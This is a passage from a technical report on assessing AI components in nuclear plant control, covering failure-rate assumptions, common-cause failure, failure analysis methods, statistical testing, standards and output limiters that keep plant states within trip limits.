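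The process-industry standard 61511 covers plants such as refineries and chemical works. Under it, engineers may not assume that a control system has fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour (0.088 a year, or about one in 11 years) unless they have built it to the standard for safety systems. ONR uses nearly the same figure. It expects control equipment that the safety case does not formally rely on to fail at least about 0.1 times a year. It applies that figure to all such equipment in a fault sequence taken together, unless the operator can justify the separate items individually.

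For complex or novel technology, ONR suggests a higher figure based on experience. If engineers commission a control system over two years and see no failures, analysts could assign it 0.5 failures a year, reasoning that a much higher rate would have produced a failure by then. The 0.5 demands a year in the opening example could come from this method. The figure is less pessimistic than it looks, because a controller that fails once a year on average has about a one-in-seven chance of running for two years without a failure. ONR accepts that commissioning differs from normal operation, but considers the figure cautious enough. It also sees a high figure as useful because the operator then has to rely mainly on something else for safety.

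The floor on the controller's failure rate determines how reliable the safety system must be. If an operator wants no more than one accident in 100,000 years from a particular fault, and the controller fails 0.088 times a year, the safety system must fail no more than about once in 8,800 demands. If the controller fails 0.5 times a year, the safety system must fail no more than once in 50,000 demands.

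ONR describes a control system that can take 100 different actions and fails once a year overall. Giving each action a rate of 0.01 failures a year would be wrong, because a single action might cause all the failures. When inspectors judge whether the plant has enough protection against one particular fault, they should allow for that fault being the "rogue". Averaging is acceptable only for adding up the risk from all 100 actions, and only where the actions have equally serious consequences and the same protection. The distinction matters for neural networks because their failures tend to cluster in particular situations. If a network controls ten valves and has run for two years without a failure, the protection against each valve's misbehaviour should be based on 0.5 failures a year.

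Besides frequency, NRC reviewers check that no control system failure would put the plant in a worse condition than the events its safety analysis already covers. ESR.10, the British principle on control system faults, sets a similar limit. Analysts do not have to calculate every variant. ONR's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022) explains that one fault sequence can represent several similar faults of different severity if it is at least as bad as any of them.

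The loss of both pumps at Browns Ferry passed this test because the plant had a procedure for it. An AI component that coordinates several pieces of equipment may not pass as easily. The safety analysis might cover a feedwater valve closing by mistake and a control rod being withdrawn accidentally, but only as separate events. Separate controllers would be unlikely to cause both at once, but a single bad output from a neural network controlling the valve and the rods could, so analysts would have to show that the safety systems can handle the combination.

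### When tripping on any doubt adds risk

The surest way to keep a failure from blocking a safety action is to trip the reactor at any doubtful sign, such as a lost signal or two sensors that disagree. But this causes more spurious actuations, so the rule's two clauses conflict. A designer who pursues only the first will eventually make the plant less safe.

The reason is that a shutdown is not the end of the matter. The fuel goes on producing heat from radioactive decay, at first several per cent of its full output, and some system has to remove it. After the Hatch shutdown, operators sent the heat through bypass valves to the turbine's condenser. A false trip creates the same need as a real one. The accident frequency then has two parts:

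accident frequency = D × p + (D + s) × q

Here D is the number of genuine demands a year, p is the chance that a needed trip fails, s is the number of false trips a year, and q is the chance that the plant fails to remove the heat after a shutdown. If D is 0.7 and q is 1 in 100,000, three invented designs compare as follows.

| Design | Chance that a needed trip fails | False trips a year | Accidents a year |
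|---|---|---|---|
| Never trips falsely | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0.000077 |
| Trips readily | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.000034 |
| Trips on any doubt | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.000108 |

The most sensitive design almost never misses a genuine demand, but it has the most accidents because it shuts the reactor down so often. The best balance depends on q. If a plant were perfectly safe once stopped, it would always be right to trip it when in any doubt. For an aircraft in flight, or a car in the fast lane of a motorway, stopping is itself dangerous, so false alarms do much more harm.

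Nuclear plants usually compromise by using two-out-of-four voting, so that one false signal does not cause a trip and one dead channel does not prevent one. If an AI component could trigger a trip by itself, a single false alarm would shut the reactor down. A component that checked the plant once a second and raised a false alarm once in a million checks would do this about 30 times a year. Frequent false alarms also encourage people to weaken the protection, as Uber did when it built a one-second delay into its test vehicle's emergency braking.

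### When one cause does both

These calculations all assume that whatever causes the demand does not damage the safety systems, and even a small exception to that assumption can overturn the result.

Return to the AI component that adds 0.5 demands a year, and assume that in one out of every 1,000 of those demands, the same failure also disables the protection. That adds 0.0005 accidents a year. All the other accidents together come to 0.00012, so a route that accounts for very few of the demands now produces about four-fifths of the accidents. Better safety systems hardly help:

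| Chance that the safety systems fail on an ordinary demand | Accidents a year from ordinary demands | Accidents a year from the shared cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0005 | 0.0017 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 0.0005 | 0.00062 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0005 | 0.000512 |

The safety systems are ten times as reliable in the third row as in the second, but the total is lower by less than a fifth. The fraction of demands with a shared cause affects the total far more. It has to fall below 1 in 10,000 before the AI component's shared failures contribute less than its ordinary ones.

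No operating record could show that a plant meets such a figure, because at 0.5 demands a year the AI component would take 2,000 years to cause 1,000 demands. The evidence has to come from the design, by showing that failures which create demands cannot spread to the safety systems. Separate sensors, one-way links and priority devices justify their cost by preventing that spread.

Two machines with no physical connection can still fail from a shared cause, which a wiring diagram would not show. The maintenance tool in the regulators' example could easily create such a cause if the operator also used it for emergency equipment. For example, the tool might wrongly learn from the records that a little water in lubricating oil does no harm. If the plant acted on that advice, it would neglect the oil in both the turbine and an emergency pump. The turbine would trip more often, and the pump might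 fail when it did.

### Estimating common-cause failures

Engineers have a standard way to include shared causes in their calculations. Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed the beta-factor model in the mid-1970s. It divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, beta, that affects all the similar components at once. For two redundant channels that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is about

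βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each channel fails once in 100 demands and there are no shared causes, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. A beta of 10 per cent raises this to about once in 930. Almost all of these failures come from shared causes, which more redundancy cannot reduce. The four-channel system discussed earlier would fail once in 250,000 demands if its channels were independent, but a beta of 5 per cent raises this to about once in 2,000.

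Guidance with standard 61508 puts beta, the share of failures that affect all channels at once, at roughly 0.5 to 10 per cent for hardware, depending on how well the channels are separated and how much their technology differs. These values would be far too low for copies of one program. Four identical neural networks that receive the same input will all give the same wrong answer, so beta is close to 100 per cent. Separate sensors help a little, because their readings differ slightly and one network may get a borderline case right.

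A single beta also doesn't show what the components have in common. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, have worked on a finer division for digital equipment. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) group components by shared features, such as a common input, functional requirement or design. They also analyse failures that cross from one system to another. This matters for the rule because a shared cause can create a demand and block the response only if it affects both the control system and the safety system.

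The CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that common-cause failure can also affect several reactor sites if they use the same AI system. If ten reactors run the same model, each may have the same average number of demands as it would with its own model, but the demands can come at the same time. A bad update might shut down all ten within an hour. The grid would lose several gigawatts of supply, and if the grid then failed, all ten reactors would need emergency power at once.

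### Do different programs fail differently?

An obvious remedy is to have different people write the programs. If their mistakes were independent, two programs that each failed once in 1,000 cases would fail together only once in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

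Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1 per cent of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. The programmers had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, even though they had not copied each other.

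Supporters of the technique objected that Knight and Leveson had used students and had not followed the strict development rules that the technique calls for. That could explain a high error rate, but it does not justify assuming that the versions fail independently. Using diverse programs still helped, since a pair of versions failed together much less often than a typical single version failed. But the experiment ruled out multiplying two versions' failure rates to estimate how often they would fail together.

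Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why we should expect such coincidences. Some inputs are harder than others for every program. If 1 per cent of situations are hard, and each program has an even chance of failing in those and never fails in the rest, then each program fails once in 200 cases. Multiplying the two rates, as if the failures were independent, gives a joint failure once in 40,000 cases. The true figure is once in 400, because both programs face the same hard situations. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller added in 1989 that joint failures can be much rarer if the two teams use methods for which different inputs are hard. In principle, two such programs could fail together even less often than independent ones.

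Different AI models do not seem to differ in that way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a job application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

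These results concern language models answering questions, so the 60 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for a feedwater controller, but the likely mechanism also applies there. Two controllers from different suppliers may both have been trained on the same plant simulator, and if the simulator misrepresents how the plant behaves after a pipe breaks, both will be wrong about it. An operator who buys a second AI model as a check on the first would need to measure how often the two fail together, especially in rare conditions, where data is scarcest.

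A conventional device that compares one temperature with a fixed limit has weaknesses too, but they have little to do with training data. The CNSC, ONR and NRC therefore suggest that in many applications, the effective approach may be to pair an AI system with the simplest technology that can keep the AI's unknown failures from causing harm.

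## Why the failures of an AI component are hard to list

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each component's failure modes, trace their effects, and record the results in a table. The method goes back to a US military procedure of 1949. It works well for a valve, but for a neural network, engineers can fill in the effects but not the most important causes.

### The table for a valve

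A feedwater valve regulates the flow of water into a steam generator. Compressed air holds it open against a spring, and the control system adjusts the air pressure through a device called a positioner. The safety system can also close the valve by releasing the air through a separate vent, which lets the spring shut it. It does this if a steam pipe breaks, because extra water would then cool the reactor too fast.

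| Failure mode | Typical causes | Creates a demand? | Blocks a safety action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes by itself | Loss of compressed air | Yes, the steam generator runs low on water | No |
| Opens by itself | Faulty positioner | Yes, the steam generator overfills | No, the separate vent still works |
| Sticks where it is | Corrosion, a seal that is too tight | Yes, if the plant changes power | Yes |
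| Leaks when closed | Worn seat, trapped debris | No | Partly, some water still gets through |
| Moves slowly | Friction | Possibly, the water level swings | Possibly, the valve may close too late |

Each row leads to a decision. The designers accept that the valve closes when it loses its air, because closed is the safe position after a pipe break, but they can add a backup air supply to make such closures rarer. A faulty positioner also creates a demand, and the separate vent prevents anything worse. Sticking breaks both clauses of the rule, so the designers put a second shut-off valve in the same pipe. Nobody would notice a leak in normal operation because it has no effect then, so the maintenance staff need a leak test. Slow movement calls for a timed closing test.

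Most of these decisions depend on the column of causes. Engineers who know that corrosion makes valves stick can look up how often it has happened to similar valves, choose a better alloy and decide how often to inspect. The list of failure modes is also close to complete, because a valve has few moving parts and industry has long seen how valves break.

FMEA can miss failures even in ordinary equipment, because analysts usually consider one failure at a time and start from parts that break. The sequencers at Turkey Point failed to start a pump although no part had broken, because the fault was in their logic.

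### The same table for a neural network

Suppose that a neural network sets the flow through this valve, using readings of temperature, pressure, water level and steam flow. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the London safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, uses control of a flow rate as an example of "limited control", in which an AI component acts by itself but only on something narrow. This is about the easiest case for an AI component that acts without waiting for a person.

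| Failure at the output | Effect on the plant | Causes that engineers can list |
|---|---|---|
| Flow too high | The steam generator overfills | Faulty output circuit, false sensor reading |
| Flow too low | The water level falls and the reactor trips | Faulty output circuit, false sensor reading |
| Right flow, too late | The water level swings after each change in power | Overloaded processor |
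| Flow oscillates | The valve wears out and the level swings | Loose connection |
| Flow frozen | The level drifts when the power changes | Crashed program |

The left-hand column is nearly complete because the output is one number that changes over time. At any moment, that number can only be too high, too low or right. Lateness, oscillation and freezing are patterns of such errors. A designer can therefore bound the output without knowing what might cause an error.

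The right-hand column covers only what could go wrong with any computer. It leaves out the cause specific to the network, a combination of genuine readings for which a healthy network on healthy hardware calculates the wrong flow. Adelard accepts that engineers may list the output failures of such a component with some confidence, but finds that predicting when they will happen is still difficult. Without knowing the causes, engineers can't look up how often a failure occurs, choose a remedy or design a test that would reveal the fault.

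Engineers cannot find every failure of a neural network by testing each combination of inputs. If the network reads 20 sensors and each reading can take 100 values, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations. A computer checking a million of them every second would need about 3 × 10²⁶ years. A conventional program with the same inputs has just as many combinations, but engineers can read its code. If the code opens the valve further whenever the level is below 40 per cent, they can test it at 39, 40 and 41 per cent and reasonably infer what happens at 20. This works only if they know where the boundaries are and can trust the program to behave predictably between them. Adelard warns that an AI component may not meet either condition, and that defects have turned up far from any boundary where a tester would look.

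It is also hard to define "too high" for the network's output. An engineer can compare a valve's position with the commanded position, but has no such reference for the network, because nobody has written down the right flow for every situation. Adelard points out that if someone had, conventional software could probably do the job. For feedwater, engineers can partly avoid this problem by judging the result, for example by counting a flow as wrong if it takes the water level outside its permitted band. That works less well where the harm appears slowly, as with the turbine maintenance tool.

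A good output can also look like a bad one. A network might cut the flow briefly before a planned rise in power to keep the level steadier overall. An operator who sees only the cut may reasonably take it for a fault and intervene.

### Behaviour learned from examples

Programmers write the code for a conventional controller from a specification, so they can trace a fault back to a line of code or a requirement. For a neural network, developers write only a general aim, such as keeping the level steady. They then adjust millions of numbers until the outputs fit the training data, which is in effect the specification, although nobody has read it as one.

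The network may therefore learn something other than what its developers intended. Adelard gives the example of a network trained to find anomalies in radiograms. If most of the positive examples came from one hospital, the network might learn to recognise the hospital's name in the corner of the image. A flow controller could make a similar mistake. Suppose operators in the training records always cut the flow shortly after a certain pump started, because that pump ran only during shutdowns. The network might then learn to cut the flow whenever the pump starts, including during a test at full power. An analyst working from the network's purpose would have no reason to put that pump in the table.

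### Small changes with large effects

A network passes its inputs through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. If each of four layers can magnify a small difference up to five times, the whole network can magnify it up to 625 times. In the worst case, a change of 0.1 per cent in one reading could then move the flow command by more than 60 per cent. Most inputs to most networks are far less sensitive than this. But the developers do not choose which inputs are so sensitive, and to find them all they would have to search the enormous space of possible inputs.

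Researchers have deliberately found such places in image recognition programs. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) shows a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from YOLOv2, a program that detects objects in images. A flow controller can run into the same problem without an attacker if the plant settles near a steep place. Ordinary electrical noise can then push the command up and down while nothing in the plant is changing, which produces the oscillation in the table.

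### Conditions missing from the training data

A network tends to do best in the conditions most common in its training data, and a well-run plant seldom provides examples of disturbances. Suppose a reactor records its readings every second for ten years and trips seven times, with ten minutes of disturbed readings each time. Only 4,200 of its roughly 315 million records come from those disturbances. A network that was wrong on all 4,200 but right on the rest would still be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

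Developers can give rare events more weight in the training data. For a leak detector, Adelard suggests including more leaks than the plant would really have. Developers can also simulate accidents, but every simulator simplifies, and nobody can say in advance how a small inaccuracy in the data will change the trained network. Neither remedy helps with an event that nobody thought of. Failures elsewhere in the plant are a particular problem, because a broken sensor or a leaking pipe can produce combinations of readings that never occur in a plant with no faults. The network is then most likely to be wrong when the safety systems are already under strain.

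Conditions also drift as sensors age, pumps wear and operators change how they run the plant, until the readings no longer resemble the training data. Drift can affect a conventional controller too, but its designers specified the range over which it must work, whereas a trained network's range depends partly on how its training examples happened to be distributed.

### Retraining

Retraining a network can change any of its outputs, because the new data can alter weights that affect them all, whereas engineers don't expect replacing a valve stem to change how the spring behaves. Adelard expects each retraining to remove some errors and introduce others, possibly in situations unrelated to the reason for the change. Even training on the same data in a different order can produce a noticeably different network.

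Suppose a flow controller fails 20 of 1,000 test cases, mostly during start-up. The developers add start-up data and retrain it, and the new version fails only 12. If the old version handled 7 of those 12 correctly, a failure table based on the old version now lists 15 failures that no longer occur and omits 7 that do. Engineers would have to repeat the whole test programme, and redo the hazard analysis wherever the new errors matter.

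### Putting a number on it

In a safety case, a known failure rate could partly make up for an incomplete list of causes of failure. The CNSC, ONR and NRC stated in 2024 that there was still no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. Adelard's report to ONR eighteen months later offers no such method, and still lists the limits of testing among the subjects that need research. Some networks produce a confidence value with each output, but Adelard advises against treating it as a probability because there is little evidence that the two correspond.

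A trained network that no longer learns is a deterministic program, so the same input normally gives the same output. Its failures can still be described by a probability, because which inputs the plant will produce is a matter of chance. Statistical testing therefore draws a sample of situations and counts the failures.

If a component fails on each demand with probability p, the chance that it gets through n demands without failing is

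(1 − p)ⁿ

To support a claim at 95 per cent confidence, the test must include enough demands that a component just worse than the claim would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the claimed probability of failure per demand, p, is small, that takes about 3/p demands without a failure. A claim of one failure in 10,000 demands therefore needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. If the test plan allows for one failure, it needs about 47,000.

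The calculation is almost the same for a component that works continuously. The component must run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure to support a claim of 0.00001 failures an hour, the lowest rate that standard 61511 allows for an ordinary control system.

If each simulated demand lasts ten minutes, a hundred computers can run 30,000 of them in about two days. Satisfying the assumptions behind the formula is harder than running this many tests.

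The test demands must occur in the same proportions as real ones. Suppose the tests leave out burst pipes, which account for 1 per cent of real demands, and the network fails in half of those cases. It could pass all 30,000 tests and still have a true failure rate of at least 1 in 200. Simulator tests support a claim about the real plant only as far as the simulator reproduces the real mix of events.

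The demands must be independent, and consecutive readings from one event are not. The 2021 report for ONR describes a test in which programs followed 759 pedestrians through video. One of the better programs missed about 24 per cent of individual sightings, and it lost about 22 per cent of the pedestrians for most of their time on screen. If the misses had been independent, it would hardly ever have lost anyone for that long. Those programs are now old, but the pattern also matters for the flow controller. If it misjudges a situation, it may go on misjudging it until the situation changes, so a thousand readings from one event may be worth little more than one test.

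**Every failure must be recognised.** For a flow controller, a program can check the water level, but where the right answer is a matter of judgement, a person has to review each case. At five minutes a case, 30,000 cases would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

**Test results apply only while the component and its surroundings stay the same.** Retraining produces a new component with no test record. An operator who retrains every three months gets at most about 2,200 hours of operation from each version. Even if a version never fails in that time, its record supports a claim of only about one failure in 730 hours, or twelve a year. A new type of pump or an ageing sensor can invalidate the results just as fully, because the old sample no longer represents the inputs the component receives.

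### Adding earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it. The 2021 report for ONR proposes a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with earlier evidence, such as how carefully the developers worked. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete starting estimate of how likely each failure rate is, but the conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 80 per cent sure that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000". It then considers every starting estimate that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

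With that starting point, about 1,700 demands without a failure are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000. Testing alone would need about 3,000. But if the engineers begin only 50 per cent sure, they need nearly 3,300, so the method saves them no testing. Its benefit therefore depends on strong earlier evidence. For conventional software, that evidence comes from development practices with a long record. AI developers do not yet have a comparable record. The method also requires representative tests and a component that does not change.

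### Starting from unsafe actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, starts with the losses to be prevented instead of a list of component failures. Analysts state these losses and the plant conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of every controller, human or automatic, with the commands it gives and the information it receives. They ask how each command could be unsafe before looking for reasons a controller might give it.

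STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command to raise the feedwater flow, they might look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when the plant needs it | The turbine takes more steam and the network leaves the flow unchanged |
| Given when it does harm | A steam pipe has broken and the network calls for more water |
| Given at the wrong time | The network waits until the level has almost reached the trip limit |
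| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The network keeps the flow high after the level has recovered |

A well-known effect in steam generators could explain the missing command. When the turbine suddenly takes more steam, the pressure in the steam generator drops and the bubbles in the water expand, so the measured level briefly rises even though the amount of water is falling. A network that has learned to cut the flow when the level is high would then cut it while the steam generator is already losing water. The sensor, network and valve would all be working, so an FMEA might have no row for this failure. Conventional controllers avoid the problem by also comparing the steam leaving with the water entering. The analysts can now check whether the network receives both measurements, and whether its training data includes sudden rises in steam demand.

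STPA can also reveal problems in how controllers interact. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the transfer of control between an AI system and an operator. The analysis found, for example, that the AI system might wait too long to ask the operator to take over, or might stop monitoring for problems before the operator had fully taken over. Either could happen without a broken part. The paper cites a 2010 incident at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, in which an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of the rods let the power climb rapidly within about 40 seconds.

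STPA does not produce probabilities, which nuclear safety analysis usually needs. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by the US power industry, worked with Sandia National Laboratories to adapt STPA for nuclear use. Their method, HAZCADS (hazards and consequences analysis for digital systems), combines STPA with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. An unsafe command from the network can then appear in the tree beside a failed pump or a broken pipe.

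This can make the network's own failure rate unnecessary. Suppose a steam pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the safety system fails to shut off the feedwater once in 1,000 attempts. The analysts can assume that the network always calls for more water after a break. The harmful combination then happens about once in a million years, provided that the network can't interfere with the shut-off. If that were too often, they would know how much extra protection the plant needed. The approach fails when the network itself causes the initial fault, because the analysts then need a figure for how often that happens. Assuming that it happens constantly would rule out any controller, so they would have to use a cautious figure of the kind ONR suggests for novel equipment.

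STPA does not find the hidden combinations of readings either. Mascherona and colleagues correctly list incomplete training data among the causes of unsafe commands, but that doesn't identify the missing data. An analyst can write "the network misjudges the level because it has not seen this situation" against every command in the diagram and still not know which situation to test. The method is most useful for setting limits that apply whichever situations the network misjudges, such as a rule that the network must never be able to raise the flow while the safety system is closing the valve.

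The results also depend on the diagram. If it leaves out the shared data network at Browns Ferry, or the effect of a maintenance tool on turbine trips, the analysis will probably miss it.

Adelard recommends analysing the same system from several viewpoints, including its equipment, its operators' tasks and its supply chain. It also wants researchers to compile a catalogue of known AI faults that analysts could use as prompts. The catalogue would make the tables longer and more consistent, but it could contain only faults that someone had already seen or imagined.

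### What functional safety standards say about AI

Functional safety standards set out how to build equipment that must work correctly to protect people. The most influential, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For functions that act on demand, level 1 requires fewer than one failure in 10 demands and level 4 fewer than one in 10,000.

The 2010 edition recommends against AI at level 2 and above. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) explains that AI can make it harder to show that software is correct, understandable, predictable and testable. The paper concludes that the standard practically forbids AI in much critical infrastructure, and describes standard 60880, which covers software in nuclear plants, as similarly strict.

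That conclusion goes further than the text of 61508. The entry concerns AI used to correct faults, one technique in a list of options for software design. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it to the assessor. But the standard contains no set of methods for developing a neural network, so developers have no accepted way to comply.

Adding a set of methods would not be straightforward. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that the standard's numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults. For software, the standard prescribes stricter development methods at higher levels but does not measure how many faults they prevent, so nobody can check whether a proposed set of methods for AI is as effective as the conventional set for the same level. The paper also notes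 that AI models for common classification tasks typically erred in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases, far too often for level 4. Models have improved greatly since 2022, but a better average score would not show how often a model fails in the particular situations that will arise at a plant.

International standards bodies have begun to fill the gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods.

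A successor, TS 22440, will turn the guidance into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the first part of TS 22440 covers the same three uses and is meant to accompany existing functional safety standards. The part with worked examples was still a draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on it.

Standard 61508 is also changing, and the IEC lists a clarification on AI among the main changes in the third edition. Under draft wording published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard would apply to class I as it stands and to class II with the extra requirements of TS 22440. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

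A large neural network is unlikely to qualify for class I, so a developer who wants to use one in a safety function will probably have to wait for the new documents and then meet both sets of requirements. A developer who uses the network only to control the feedwater and relies on conventional equipment for protection can already build that equipment to the 2010 edition.

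## Making every possible AI output harmless

If none of the commands an AI component can send would harm the plant, engineers do not need to know why it might send a wrong one. They can assume that the component outputs anything its connection allows, at any time and in any order, and then show that the plant still stays away from its trip limits. This argument holds even for a badly trained network, because it does not depend on how the network behaves.

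Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, distinguish making an AI component safe from using it safely, and consider safe use more practical for the most capable networks. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, similarly argue that attention has shifted from safe use to safe AI when it should have shifted in the opposite direction.

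An AI system can be safe to use and still break the rule. In a plant with a proven, independent safety system, Winther and Fredriksen expect unexpected AI behaviour to trigger that system, and they class this as a reliability problem that needs less rigorous evidence. But under the rule's second clause, each trigger is a demand on the safety system and counts against the design. Meeting the rule therefore requires showing that the plant will stay clear of its trip limits, which is harder than showing that it will survive reaching them.

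### The condition to prove

Let N be the set of plant states in normal operation, where a state is a full list of the quantities that determine what the plant does next, such as power, pressure and water level. Let U be the set of output sequences that the limits on the AI component permit, and S the no-trip region, in which every measurement is on the safe side of its trip limit. Write x(t) for the plant's state at time t. The condition is:

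for every starting state in N and every output sequence in U, x(t) lies in S at all times t

U contains sequences because a series of individually harmless commands can cause harm. It includes a frozen output, a wildly fluctuating one and no output at all. The calculation must also include ordinary disturbances, such as a change in demand from the grid, which analysts usually treat as a second input that can take any value within a stated range.

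### Finding every state the plant can reach

The reachable states are all the states the plant can enter from its normal starting states under the permitted outputs. The condition is met if they all lie inside the no-trip region.

Suppose a power setpoint stands at 97 per cent and can move by up to 1 point a minute between 95 and 100. It can be anywhere from 96 to 98 after one minute, from 95 to 99 after two, and from 95 to 100 after three or more. Suppose also that each minute the actual power moves halfway from its old value to the setpoint. If both start between 95 and 100, the new power is the average of two numbers in that range, so it stays in the range that minute and every minute after. A set of states that the plant cannot leave once inside is called an invariant set. Finding one that contains the plant's starting state establishes limits on all its future states without simulation.

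Real plants are rarely this simple. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) explains that for many types of system, no algorithm can always decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. Analysts therefore calculate a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones. If no state in the set reaches a trip limit, the plant can't reach one. If some state does, the result is inconclusive, because the plant may be unable to reach that state.

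One way to calculate such a set is to take all the starting states together, move them forward by one second under every permitted output, enclose the result in a simple shape and repeat. Another is to look for a barrier, a boundary around the starting states that no path can cross outwards. Methods that divide the possible states into a grid soon require too much computation as the number of quantities grows. With 100 divisions for each quantity, three quantities need a million cells and eleven need 10²².

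*Formal Analysis of Drum-Boiler Units*, by El-Guindy, Han and Althoff, applied the step-by-step method to a boiler at a 450-megawatt power plant in Munich. The boiler had tripped several times because the water in its steam drum rose or fell more than 300 millimetres from the normal level. A new conventional controller performed better, but the operators doubted that it was safe. The researchers compared their model with a year of measurements and found that its water level was wrong by at most about 14 millimetres. Their calculation allowed for any error up to that size. It showed that the level would stay within its limits during a load change of 40 megawatts, the largest that the grid operator could request. The grid operator gives five minutes' notice, and the calculation took as little as 41 seconds. Simulating every combination of extreme starting values would have taken about 17 minutes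 and would not have proved that the values in between were safe.

This result does not cover an AI component that can choose the load freely, because the load in the calculation followed one fixed path up or down. Letting the load vary freely would enlarge the reachable set, perhaps as far as a trip limit. The 14 millimetres came from past measurements, so a fault absent from those measurements could produce a larger error.

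### Three places to set a limit

Adelard describes three kinds of output limit. The first is the AI component's own output format. A component that can send only 16-bit integers has 65,536 possible outputs. If the receiving equipment maps these onto powers from 95 to 100 per cent, every possible message is a permitted setpoint. However, the format does not limit the rate of change, because one message can set the power to 95 per cent and the next to 100. The limit also depends on the mapping, so the same messages will produce different setpoints if a technician later rescales the receiver to cover 0 to 120 per cent.

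A conventional limiter is a small program or circuit between the AI component and the plant. It can limit how fast the AI's output changes as well as its range, because it can store the last value it passed on. It should run on separate hardware, so that the AI component cannot slow it down or overwrite it. It also has to handle outputs that are not ordinary numbers. Computers represent an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero, as NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number is false. A limiter that only replaces values above 100 and values below 95 would therefore pass NaN to the plant. The limiter also needs a rule for when the AI component sends no output, such as holding the last value.

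A physical stop can keep a valve from opening far enough to exceed a certain flow, and no software fault can remove it. But it cannot limit how often the valve moves, and it restricts everything that uses the valve. If the safety system ever needs the valve fully open, a stop installed because of the AI component would block a safety action.

A fixed limit has to be tight enough for the worst plant conditions, so it may be needlessly tight the rest of the time. A reference governor is a limiter that adapts to the plant's state. The one in *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) uses the set of all combinations of plant state and constant setpoint that would never break a limit. If the current state and the requested setpoint are not a combination in that set, the governor changes the setpoint so that they are.

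The governor depends on the accuracy of its model of the plant. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a simulation of a salt-cooled reactor in which a governor cut back a requested power change that would have taken the temperature at a heat exchanger's outlet above 890 kelvin. The temperature still passed the limit, because the governor's model slightly underestimated it while the power was changing. That model had been trained on data, so the governor had one of the weaknesses it was supposed to protect against. Allowing for the largest measured model error, as in Munich, would reduce this risk. A fixed limit is less flexible, but enforcing it doesn't require running a model of the plant.

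### A reactor power setpoint

Suppose that an AI component sets a reactor's power between 95 and 100 per cent and can change it by at most 1 point a minute. A conventional limiter enforces both restrictions. The reactor trips at 109 per cent. The sensors may read up to 2 points too high, and the true power may overshoot the setpoint by up to 3 points. The remaining margin is

109 − 100 − 2 − 3 = 4 points

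No sequence of outputs within the limits can then cause a high-power trip. Analysts have to repeat the calculation for every other measurement that can trip the reactor, since a change in power also affects temperatures, pressures and water levels.

The result depends on how they arrived at the 3 points of overshoot. Suppose that engineers measured it by raising the power once from 95 to 100. The power overshot by 3 points and then oscillated, each swing going the opposite way and reaching 60 per cent of the size of the one before. If the AI component times each rise and fall to reinforce the oscillation, the overshoots add up:

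3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 points

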